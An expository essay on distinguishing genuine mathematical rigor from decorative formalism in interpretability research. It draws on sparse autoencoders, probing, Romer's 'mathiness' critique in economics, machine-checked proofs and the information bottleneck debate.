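# Telling genuine rigor from decorative formalism in interpretability research

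## Formal claims about neural networks and the parts they are made of

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn in training and how their internal computations produce their outputs. The people who build a network design its training process but don't choose what it learns, so researchers have to look inside to find out. Many of their findings are formal claims, which are statements about a neural network that rest on a mathematical definition, theorem or model. A paper may define a "feature" as a vector, prove that an algorithm recovers such vectors, derive a score from axioms, or state that a network implements a particular causal model. Some formal claims would be impossible to state or test without the mathematics. In other cases the mathematics is decorative formalism, meaning that the main claim would be just as well supported without it.

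A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks another network's internal state into a few pieces, called features, that researchers hope to be able to read. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) proves that its SAE training algorithm recovers every true feature if the data come from a statistical model specified in the paper. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) applies SAEs to language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models. The second paper trained its SAEs with a different, more common method, so neither paper refutes the other.

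The theorem guarantees that the algorithm will find a network's features if the network's internal states are sparse mixtures of those features, as the statistical model assumes. It cannot establish that a network meets this condition. Neither can a high interpretability score, since networks that have learned nothing can score about as high. Both results are sound, but together they don't prove that a language model's true features are now known.

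### Activations, directions and the tools that read them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The list at one internal point for an input x is called an activation, written h(x). In a large language model, it typically has between 1,000 and 4,000 entries. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers often take h(x) from there.

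An activation h(x) is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector v, and the projection v·h(x) measures how far the activation lies along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions. Under this hypothesis, the projection roughly measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding v to the activation pushes the output towards that concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and lists many counterexamples.

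Most formal claims in the field rely on one of four tools, and it is useful to state exactly what each tool outputs.

- A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property off activations. It outputs a prediction for each input and, over a test set, an accuracy. A linear probe also yields a direction.
- An attribution method outputs one number for each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, meant to say how much that feature contributed to the network's output. A saliency map is such scores drawn over an image.
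- An SAE rebuilds each activation h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. Training in the standard version minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so that the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes having much active at once. The output is a dictionary and, for each input, a short list of active entries. The entries come without names. People, or another language model, supply those afterwards.
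- A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections among them, said to carry out a given behaviour.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it. They set its contribution to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. They can also ablate a single direction in an activation h by replacing h with h − (v·h)v, where v is the unit vector in that direction. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

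*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associations are on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions are above them, and counterfactuals about a single case are at the top. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above. For example, a trained SAE supports the claim that a certain sparse set of directions reconstructs the data well, but not that it is the only such set. Ablating a circuit can show that the ablation changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, which does not establish that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

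### A toy claim in five parts

Consider an invented claim about a language model that reads film reviews: direction v encodes sentiment. The paper behind it might run as follows.

We say a vector v encodes sentiment if rewriting a review from negative to positive, with all else unchanged, always shifts the activation by v.

Assumption: the positive and negative reviews in the dataset are alike in everything except sentiment.

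Then v equals the average activation over positive reviews minus the average over negative reviews.

Correspondence: "sentiment" is the attitude the review expresses, "activation" is the residual stream at layer 12, and the dataset's labels record the former.

Measurement: projections onto the v found this way sort unseen reviews into positive and negative with 85% accuracy.

Any of these can fail while the other four stand.

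Suppose the paper had said that v encodes sentiment if h(x) = s(x)v + n(x), where s(x) is +1 or −1 according to the label and n(x) is a remainder whose average is the same for both labels. This definition looks more mathematical, but the claim can no longer be false, because half the difference between the average h(x) for each label satisfies it for any network and any labels, even labels assigned by coin flip. The subtraction still works and the accuracy is still 85%.

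The assumption fails if most of the positive reviews happen to be of comedies and most of the negative ones of horror films. The difference of averages is then v + t, where t is the shift due to genre. The algebra still holds, and accuracy on unseen reviews from the same collection may even rise, because genre helps predict the label. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for a real theorem, which guarantees that one type of SAE recovers the concepts that vary in its training pairs, up to reordering and rescaling. If sentiment and topic always vary together in those pairs, the recovered concept corresponds to neither one alone. Theorems about SAEs tend to have conditions like this. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the true features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026)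 proves an identifiability theorem that requires the underlying directions to be nearly perpendicular and few of them to be active together. Whether a given language model meets such conditions has to be tested empirically, because the proofs don't establish it.

The derivation can fail because the proof contains a mistake, or because the conclusion goes further than a correctly proved theorem. Suppose the toy paper concludes that the network uses v to determine what it writes next. That conclusion does not follow, because nothing in the derivation refers to the network's output. Joshi and colleagues find that this move from an association to a causal statement recurs in the literature.

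Correspondence, the link between the symbols and what they are supposed to stand for, is harder to check from the text alone. Layer 12 might respond only to words like "great" and "awful". If the rewritten reviews differ only in such words, the direction encodes vocabulary, even though the shift is constant, the dataset is balanced and the averages are correct. A phrase like "not great" would distinguish vocabulary from sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, an early language model. They compared its first and tenth layers on 27 examples where the context negates a loaded word. For the direction found by subtracting averages, the projection at the negated word flipped in 89% of cases. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a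 Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. They then gave the model a sentence about taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vectors' activity changed with the dose, which vocabulary alone would not explain.

A probe's accuracy of 85% can be calculated correctly and still not measure what readers think it measures. The probe may have memorised its labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses control tasks in which every word gets a random label, and notes that a probe can score high on these too, because the same words occur in training and test and the probe can memorise each word's label. The network may also have contributed very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*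 (2025) reports results from linear probes for sentiment at each layer of BERT, an older language model, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers preserve much of the information in the input words, so a comparison with guessing credits the network with information that was already in the input. This does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and the gap between the trained and random networks did widen in the later layers.

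Educational testing has a procedure for this problem, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends for machine learning. Researchers state the inference they want to draw from a score and the conditions under which it would be valid, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The toy result would probably shrink to "sentiment labels are readable from layer 12", which is true but much weaker than the paper's intended claim.

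### Six criteria

The failures above, and a few that the toy paper was never at risk of, suggest a checklist of six questions for any formal claim.

1. Reference: do the symbols measure what the words say they measure?
2. Derivation: do the assumptions hold for the network in question, and does the theorem support the conclusion?
3. Comparison: does the result beat a null model, a case in which the claimed mechanism is known to be absent?
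4. Intervention: does the claim survive ablation, so that removing the component changes the behaviour as the claim implies?
5. Uniqueness: does the evidence exclude rival explanations?
6. Prediction: could the claim have failed?

The real sentiment direction does well on several of these. Tigges and colleagues found it by five different methods, using a few dozen adjectives in template reviews, and the five results pointed in similar directions (cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99). They then took pairs of real film reviews with opposite sentiment and replaced the activation's value along the direction in one review with its value from the other. With the best of the five methods, this flipped the model's prediction 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Ablating the direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. The claim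 therefore passes the intervention test and one comparison, the one with a random direction.

Comparing a direction with random directions in the same trained network tests whether it is special, but only a comparison with an untrained network can test whether training made it so. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve differential equations, shows how a null model can be too easy to beat. If one shuffles a concept's values across the points of the grid, the real values always correlate better with the SAE's features than the shuffled ones do, because shuffling destroys smoothness and any smooth quantity then passes. The study therefore compares each trained network with untrained ones of the same architecture, and with networks trained on other equations. Even a good null model provides only limited evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation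 checks necessary but not sufficient, because an attribution method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of uniqueness with a thought experiment. A model translates English into Spanish, and in its toy training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el", and it could be detecting either doctors or men. The model is biased if the neuron detects doctors, since it then infers gender from profession, but not if the neuron detects men. Every training example fits both readings, and so does every ablation on those examples, so more data of the same kind will not help. Testing an input that fits only one description, such as a man who is not a doctor, would help. A milder form of this doubt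 applies to the sentiment direction, because showing that one direction matters does not show that nothing else in the network represents sentiment.

A prediction has to risk being wrong. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that interpretability claims should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues took this kind of risk. They first measured how strongly each emotion vector's activation correlated with the model's preference for various activities. Then they added 35 of the vectors to the model's activations, one at a time, and measured how far the preferences shifted. The size of the shift tracked the earlier correlation closely (r = 0.85). If the vectors had been mere by-products of the model's processing, the shifts could have been near zero.

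### The removal test

A piece of mathematics is decorative if you can replace its definitions, theorems and notation with plain words without losing any predictions, measurements or grounds for ruling out a rival explanation.

The toy paper's two-line derivation is not decorative, because without it there is no reason to think that subtracting two averages finds v, or that the mix of genres matters. A researcher can also use the expression v + t to predict that balancing the genres will move the estimate by t, and then check.

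A second version of the paper might add that the maps h ↦ h + av, for all real numbers a, form a one-parameter group acting on activation space, and call it the symmetry group of sentiment. This is correct, but it is correct for every vector in every such space, because adding av and then bv always equals adding (a + b)v. Deleting the passage would not change the experiment, which adds multiples of v to see whether the text turns more positive. The group would contribute something if the paper also claimed that the output follows the same rule, for instance that the log-odds of a positive continuation rise by an equal amount with each equal step along v. That claim is measurable, and for a real network it may well be false once the steps get large.

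The same theorem can pass this test in one argument and fail it in another. In the paper by Chen and colleagues, the recovery guarantee is itself a main result, so deleting the theorem would remove that result. Their experiments on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters use an improved variant of the algorithm, and the comparisons with other training recipes would stand without the theorem. If someone else cited the theorem to argue that the features found in a chatbot are the true ones, it would be decorative, at least until someone showed that the chatbot's activations fit the statistical model. The economist Paul Romer uses "mathiness" for a mix of words and symbols that leaves room for slippage between the two. That is a related but different fault, since the symmetry group of sentiment could be free of slippage and still add nothing to the argument.

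Decoration also differs from honest error. In the genre example, the conclusion depended on mathematics with a wrong assumption, so it has to change. If a referee found a mistake in a theorem and the authors could drop it without changing any other sentence, the theorem was decorative, whether or not it was correct. This test doesn't require guessing the authors' motives.

Exploratory notation deserves more patience. Researchers often write symbols down before they know what they want to claim, and a good choice of symbols can help them see what to measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets a standard that seems about right. It describes every explanation by three choices: the questions it should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. Researchers need not write these out formally, but they should be able to state them if asked. Work meant to generate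 hypotheses rather than test them is exempt until somebody uses its notation as evidence. For example, a paper can write "let v be the sentiment direction" while exploring an idea, but the notation becomes decorative if that line is later cited as a reason to believe that such a direction exists.

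## The mathiness critique in economics and machine learning

The word "mathiness" comes from a dispute about economic growth. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer accused several well-known colleagues, including his former adviser Robert Lucas, of using loose mathematics to defend models in which no firm has any power over prices. Romer's own models give innovators some monopoly power, because otherwise nobody has a reason to pay for an idea that everyone else can copy. He was therefore a party to the dispute, which matters when weighing his criticism of the other side.

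Romer's general point doesn't depend on who was right about growth. He argues that a mathematical theory needs two links, one from its words to its symbols and one from its theoretical statements to things people can observe. His model case is Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory. Solow linked the word "capital" to a variable in his equations, and linked that variable to figures in the national accounts and to physical machines and buildings. Someone who uses the theory to say that capital has doubled is therefore making a specific claim that could be wrong.

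Romer's example of loose links is a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, who add a new input to production and call it "location". This input has no unit of measurement, and its name refers to nothing observable. Economic geographers had already given "location" a precise meaning, but it doesn't carry over because McGrattan and Prescott use quite different equations. They also state, without explanation, that a country's supply of location is proportional to its number of residents. The model therefore implies that output rises when a population grows by adding children and pensioners, even if the workforce stays the same. Romer asks what mechanism would cause this and whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a 5-year-old, but neither question can be answered from the equations.

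A word can also have an exact meaning that the equations contradict. Michele Boldrin and David Levine titled a 2008 paper "Perfectly competitive innovation", but the innovator in their model starts out as the only supplier of a new good. The model is "competitive" only because they assume that this monopolist takes the price as given.

### Two limits that disagree

Romer's most detailed example is a 2014 paper by Lucas and Benjamin Moll. In their model, people become more productive by meeting others who know more than they do. Growth can continue forever only if there is always someone better to learn from, so Lucas and Moll first assume that knowledge initially has no upper limit. Romer calls this assumption P, for the Pareto distribution. Under P, the growth rate approaches a constant γ (about 2% a year in Romer's plots) as time goes to infinity.

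P is hard to justify, since it means that all the knowledge anyone will ever use is already in somebody's head at the start. Lucas and Moll therefore offer an alternative they call "observationally equivalent". In it, knowledge starts out limited, and new knowledge arrives at a rate β, which can be arbitrarily low. Eventually the economy becomes a P economy. g(β, T) denotes its growth rate at date T.

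Suppose you fix β and let T go to infinity. However low β is, the switch happens at some point, so growth tends to γ. This holds for every β, so it still holds as β shrinks to zero:

lim(β→0) lim(T→∞) g(β, T) = γ

Now fix the date instead, say year 300, and let β shrink. The switch happens later and later until it lies far beyond year 300, and growth in year 300 falls to zero. The same is true of any other date:

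lim(T→∞) lim(β→0) g(β, T) = 0

Romer states a stronger result in the paper's online *Appendix*. For any date T and any margin ε, however small, growth stays below ε from the start until T if β is low enough.

The simple formula g = γ(1 − e^(−βT)) behaves in the same way, though it is not the one in the model. With γ = 2%, growth in year 300 is 2.0% if new knowledge takes about 50 years to arrive (1/β = 50), 0.5% if it takes 1,000 years, and 0.06% if it takes 10,000 years. An economist with a table of growth rates could easily tell the last of these economies from a P economy. The two economies' growth rates match only in the limit as time goes to infinity, which nobody can observe.

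Romer doesn't count honest mistakes as mathiness, since anyone who does mathematics makes them. His example is a proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas that requires α/γ to be less than 1 (γ is again a growth rate). The same page includes the equation γ = αγ/(γ + δ), which rearranges to α/γ = 1 + δ/γ, and that is greater than 1 because δ and γ are both positive. Romer's distinction seems right. The symbols in the 2009 proof have clear meanings, so a reader can find the error by checking the algebra. Lucas and Moll calculated their limit correctly, but they used it to claim that two things are "observationally equivalent", and a limit at infinity can't support that claim about observations. Romer and others told them so before publication, and they kept the claim.

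### Who is guilty of mathiness?

One can also accuse Romer's own argument of mathiness, on the grounds that it proves a proposition about a mathematical curiosity and presents it as a fact about economies. The rate β is a property of an economy, and 1/β is roughly the wait for new knowledge. Letting β go to zero first describes an economy in which new knowledge never arrives, and no real economy is like that. The sensible case is an economy observed long after 1/β, where growth is 2%, as Lucas and Moll say.

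This is partly right, because for any particular β, growth does approach 2% if you wait long enough. But Lucas and Moll wrote that new knowledge could arrive "at arbitrarily low frequency", which makes the wait arbitrarily long. If they had claimed equivalence only for dates well after 1/β, they would have been right, and readers could have asked whether real economies meet that condition. Romer's two limits show only that the condition was missing, not that real economies fail to meet it.

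A second dispute concerns Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's formula for the ratio of wealth to income, s/g, where s is the net saving rate (saving after depreciation) and g is the growth rate. If growth halves and s stays fixed, the ratio doubles. Following a critique by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, Romer calculates that if net saving is 10%, depreciation is 3% and growth falls from 3% to 1.5%, gross saving (before depreciation) has to rise from 18% to 25%. The phrase "a fixed saving rate" therefore obscures a large increase in how much people save. Romer praises Piketty and Zucman's data, but suggests that they kept the theory thin because readers no longer expect more.

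Brad DeLong, another economist, replied in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that Krusell and Smith were the ones engaging in mathiness. They had set depreciation at 10% a year, while Piketty's historical estimates for a whole economy are between 1% and 2%. In Belle Époque France, where capital was worth about seven years of output, a 10% rate would mean that depreciation used up 70% of output. Krusell and Smith later revised the figure to 5%.

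Romer's complaint concerns what the word "saving" stands for, and DeLong's concerns whether the number for depreciation matches the world, so both can be correct. They also interact. With depreciation at 1.5%, in the middle of Piketty's range, Romer's calculation has gross saving rising from about 14% to 18%, a smaller but hardly negligible change. Readers can check all of this without deciding which paper deserves the label "mathiness". The label is more useful when applied to a particular term or symbol than to a whole paper, let alone to its authors.

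Romer applied the mathiness critique to people too. His blog post *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"* treats persistent disagreement as a sign that some participants have given up the norms of science, and says that the usual protection is to exclude them. Watson (2015), a political economist, objects that this presumes a single right answer to every problem of social organisation. People want different things from economic institutions, so economic theory may have to be plural, and Romer defines the subject in a way that rules this out. This seems a good objection to excluding people but a weak one to Romer's criticism of mathiness, since a pluralist has as much reason as anyone to ask what the unit of "location" is. Watson's warning also has some force outside economics, because researchers who want different things from an explanation can disagree for a long time without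 acting in bad faith.

### The same complaint in machine learning

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) brought the term "mathiness" to machine learning and broadened it to mean mathematics that obfuscates or impresses when it should clarify. This broader meaning includes a fault that Romer was not writing about, which the economist Dietz Vollrath calls "decorative math", additions to a simple model that give readers more notation to track without changing any of its conclusions. Vollrath, quoted in *Mathiness in economics*, Bruegel's round-up of the 2015 debate, points out that Romer was criticizing the gap between language and mathematics.

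Lipton and Steinhardt's first example is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to an experimental paper without supporting its main claim. They begin with Steinhardt's own paper on a learning algorithm, which included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had limited relevance to the algorithm. A far better-known case is Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. The paper that introduced it contains a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, roughly those where the error forms a single valley. But the paper focused on neural networks, whose error surfaces are not like that. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. This comes close to a natural experiment on the removal test, because the theorem failed and the reasons for using Adam, which had always been experimental, were as good as before.

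Other claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. A 2014 paper argued that neural networks are hard to train because of saddle points (places where the error surface curves up in some directions and down in others) rather than bad local minima. As part of its evidence, it cited a physics paper on random surfaces and stated that in high dimensions all local minima are likely to have an error close to the lowest possible. This sounds like a theorem, but Lipton and Steinhardt could not find one to check. The claim might mean that the gap between these errors and the lowest possible error vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, or only that the gap is small for typical settings. They suspect it is partly the latter. The ambiguity resembles the one in Lucas and Moll, since a statement about a limit alone implies nothing about any finite case. Lipton and Steinhardt add that the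 paper tested its broader point, that minima tend to have lower error than saddle points, and stated it more clearly.

They also complain that researchers invoke theorems too broadly. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, roughly, no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Researchers often cite it to excuse methods without guarantees. But the theorem does not rule out learning procedures with guarantees, and nobody needs a method to perform well averaged over all possible problems.

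Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors who are unsure about a theorem ask whether they would rely on the explanation themselves to make a prediction or get a system to work. A theorem can be correct, elegant and difficult and still fail this test.

Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts thought that such standards would slow the field down. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition proposed several techniques at once without testing them separately, and some turned out to be unnecessary. Running the missing ablations would have taken a lot of computation, and Lipton and Steinhardt grant that the delay was perhaps not worth it. However, saving time is a much better reason to skip experiments than to include spurious theorems, because writing the theorems takes extra time.

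### Can readers tell the difference?

Researchers may add a useless theorem to help a paper get through review. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced postdoc advised him that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works and didn't approve of it.

Romer expects the consequences to be severe, and borrows an argument from the economics of used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a lemon, they offer an average price. Owners of good cars then keep them, which makes the remaining cars worse and lowers the price further, until only lemons are for sale. Readers of theory are in a similar position, but they spend time instead of money. While mathiness is rare, they discount mathematical papers slightly and still think it worthwhile to check the derivations, the meanings of the symbols and the implications for measurement. After enough disappointments,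 they stop taking any paper with symbols seriously. Authors then gain nothing extra from careful theory and stop producing it, so only mathiness remains, because it takes little effort to produce.

As evidence that this had already happened in growth theory, Romer cites a slip in Lucas's 2009 proof that colleagues, referees and editors all missed, and the publication of Lucas and Moll's paper with its claim intact. Two examples are not much evidence about a whole discipline. In *Mathiness*, the economist Joshua Gans says that the spread of mathiness is worth testing, and he gives some evidence against it from his own experience, in which reviewers did read the mathematics. He had relied on a published theorem that turned out to be false. The reviewers noticed, asked him to fix the problem, and rejected his paper when he couldn't. The false theorem, however, stayed in print without a correction.

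The lemons argument assumes that readers can't easily tell good mathematics from bad. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested something close to this. He recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88%, a PhD for the rest) and experience reading research reports. Each rated the quality of the research in two real abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract described food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other described how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

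| Field of degree | Participants | Mean advantage of the abstract with the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.004) but modest, at a bit under a quarter of the standard deviation. Experience didn't seem to help, since people who had read over 100 reports showed an effect no weaker than those who had read 10 to 100. The field of the degree mattered more. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training protects people from the effect, but he notes that the experiment did not test this and that some other difference between the groups could be responsible. No direct replication appears to have been published, so the results in individual rows are tentative, especially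 those based on 16 and 31 people.

This study suggests that equations would not fool most machine learning reviewers, since most of them would belong in the first row, though people sometimes cite it as showing that equations fool reviewers in general. But a spurious theorem is harder to detect than Eriksson's equation. The theorem makes sense and may well be true, so a reader has to understand the whole paper to see that it supports nothing. A closer comparison may be *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), in which reviewers and meta-reviewers judged the quality of other people's reviews, some of which the experimenters had lengthened without adding anything of value. The long versions scored 4.29 on average and the short ones 3.73, so padding can impress people who know the work well. Whether padding with correct mathematics does the same is an open question that would not be difficult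 to test.

### Once proofs are cheap

In 2015, even bad formal work took some effort to produce, but by late 2026 AI systems write formal arguments in bulk. Lehalle (2026) reports in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that automated submissions have overwhelmed journals and that several have stopped evaluating new manuscripts. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models the problem from the editor's side. As papers become easier to produce, their scope becomes a worse guide to their quality, and a fixed amount of reviewer time yields less verified knowledge even if the editor responds as well as possible. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), another economic model, readers trust authors with a high reputation without checking, ignore those with a low one, and verify only those in between. This outcome is less bleak than Romer's collapse, except for newcomers, whose sound theorems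 may be ignored. Both results are derived from models and have yet to be tested against observation.

Machine-checked proofs ought to help, because the lemons argument assumes that readers can't easily tell whether a derivation is valid. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed rules, so a reader can learn whether it is valid with almost no effort. Language models are unreliable without such a check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes their typical failure as fluent, plausible and wrong, and cites a 2025 benchmark on which the strongest model tested "proved" false theorems about 29% of the time. It recommends taking verification from a source that the model cannot satisfy just by agreeing with it.

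Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, explains that a proof assistant certifies that a conclusion follows from its hypotheses. It does not check whether the hypotheses are reasonable or whether the formal statement matches the surrounding prose. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists errors that can occur when a system translates an informal claim into a formal one. The translation may lose an assumption, reverse an implication, change the order of "for every" and "there is", or replace the claim with a different one that can be proved.

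Lucas and Moll's claim shows how little a certificate would have changed. Consider two statements:

- For every β, there is a date after which growth stays close to γ.
- There is a date after which growth stays close to γ for every β.

The first claim is true and the second is false, so a proof assistant would accept a proof of the first but not of the second. An author could still prove the first and then write "observationally equivalent" in the abstract.

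Disputes of this kind have already begun. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time under a smooth external force. Coretto reports that critics soon argued that the Lean theorem establishes less than the accompanying paper claims. The disagreement was entirely about what the theorem states, and nobody had to argue about whether the steps were valid.

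Formal checking does make that disagreement easier to have, because every hypothesis must be written down. Coretto formalised five classical results in statistics and counted 32 conditions with mathematical content. The original sources stated 22 of them and left 9 implicit. The last was a real gap in a standard proof, which used a law of large numbers at a randomly varying point, where the usual version does not apply. The repair was already known, but the phrase "under the usual regularity conditions" had hidden the need for it.

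Someone still has to read the hypotheses, and AI reviewers may not be ready to do it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, then tested several AI reviewers on the results. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores fell only slightly.

The mathematician André Joyal, whom Lehalle quotes, hoped in 2018 that automatic proof checking would free referees to decide only whether a result is interesting. For theorems about neural networks, referees would at least also have to check whether the assumptions hold for real networks. A Lean proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers a network's true features would compile even if no language model's activations satisfied the theorem's assumptions.

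## Whether the symbols measure what the words say

A proof assistant also cannot check whether a symbol measures what a paper says it measures. This is Romer's link between words and symbols, and it can fail even when the definition is exact and every calculation is right. Two well-known accounts of neural networks had this problem. One described a falling curve as the compression of information, and the other described an arrangement of vectors as the geometry of concepts.

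### Compression that depends on the bins

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty in a variable X is its entropy, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), which comes out in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a choice among 4,096 equally likely patterns has 12. If H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T, then

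I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

For a network, X is the input and T is one layer's activation, so I(X;T) is the number of bits about the input that the layer keeps.

According to the information bottleneck principle, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed in 1999, a good T keeps whatever helps to predict the correct label Y and discards the rest. Formally, it minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about the label. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks do this by themselves. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 12-bit patterns into two classes, using tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate the mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into.

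During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(T;Y) rose. I(X;T) then fell slowly for thousands of epochs. They called this second period the compression phase, attributed it to the randomness of the usual training procedure, and believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

But I(X;T) cannot fall in such a network. Because tanh is strictly increasing, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activation, even in a layer with only two neurons. The exact activation therefore identifies which of the 4,096 patterns produced it, so I(X;T) is 12 bits throughout training. If the inputs are continuous, it is infinite, because an exact activation determines the input to any number of decimal places. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) repeated the estimate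 for the 2017 network with narrower and narrower bins, and the curves rose and flattened towards 12 bits.

A neuron might output 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for four equally likely inputs. Each output identifies its input, so the true mutual information is 2 bits. With two bins, split at 0.5, half the inputs land in each bin and the estimate is 1 bit. With ten bins of width 0.1, each input lands in a separate bin and the estimate is 2 bits. If training then pushes the outputs to 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, the ten-bin estimate drops to 1 bit. This looks like compression, although each output still identifies its input. With a hundred bins, the estimate would stay at 2 bits.

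Binning can also show a false gain in information when a neuron's outputs are only rescaled. If the neuron has no upper limit and its weights grow until its outputs are ten times larger, at 1, 2, 8 and 9, bins of width 0.5 give 2 bits where they used to give 1.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019, updating a 2018 conference paper) found both effects in practice in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reran the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared. A model with one hidden neuron shows why. As the weight on its input grows, the binned information in a ReLU neuron keeps rising, while in a tanh neuron it rises and then falls to about 1 bit because nearly all outputs end up close to −1 or 1.

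Saxe and colleagues also tested the claims that the randomness of training causes compression and that compression prevents overfitting. Tanh networks compressed just as much when trained on the full dataset at every step, which involves no randomness, so compression didn't depend on that randomness. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data overfitted while compressing, and some networks without any nonlinearity generalised well without compressing.

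They did find something closer to the original intuition. In a linear network with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, information about the useless inputs rose at first and then fell. But it fell while the network was still fitting the data, not in a separate later phase, and information about the input as a whole showed no compression.

### Tishby's reply and what survived

Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv responded while the 2018 paper was still under review. They wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and offered a ReLU network that does show two phases (quoted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. Another group, using its own estimator, found the two phases in the ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues had offered as a counterexample.

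The reply was partly right, because Saxe and colleagues had binned their ReLU activations over one fixed range throughout training, so their rising curves depended on the bins too. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits the bins to each layer and epoch, and finds that fixed bins consistently understate compression in ReLU networks. But better bins don't solve the basic problem, because the network has no finite, changing quantity for them to estimate.

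Shwartz-Ziv addresses this deeper objection in a doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every activation already sits in a bin, and the rounding can be treated as a little noise. The 2017 paper had made a related argument in a section on why information measures need noise to be informative about a deterministic function. This seems right in principle, but it justifies only the bins that the computer uses. A standard 32-bit number can take about four billion values, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins.

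Lorenzen and colleagues tested the finite-precision argument fairly by training networks that round their own activations to a small number of levels. Because the rounding is part of the network, later layers see only the rounded values, and researchers can calculate I(X;T) exactly. The output layer always compressed in these networks. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. So the original finding was not purely an artefact of binning, but the critics were right that it isn't general.

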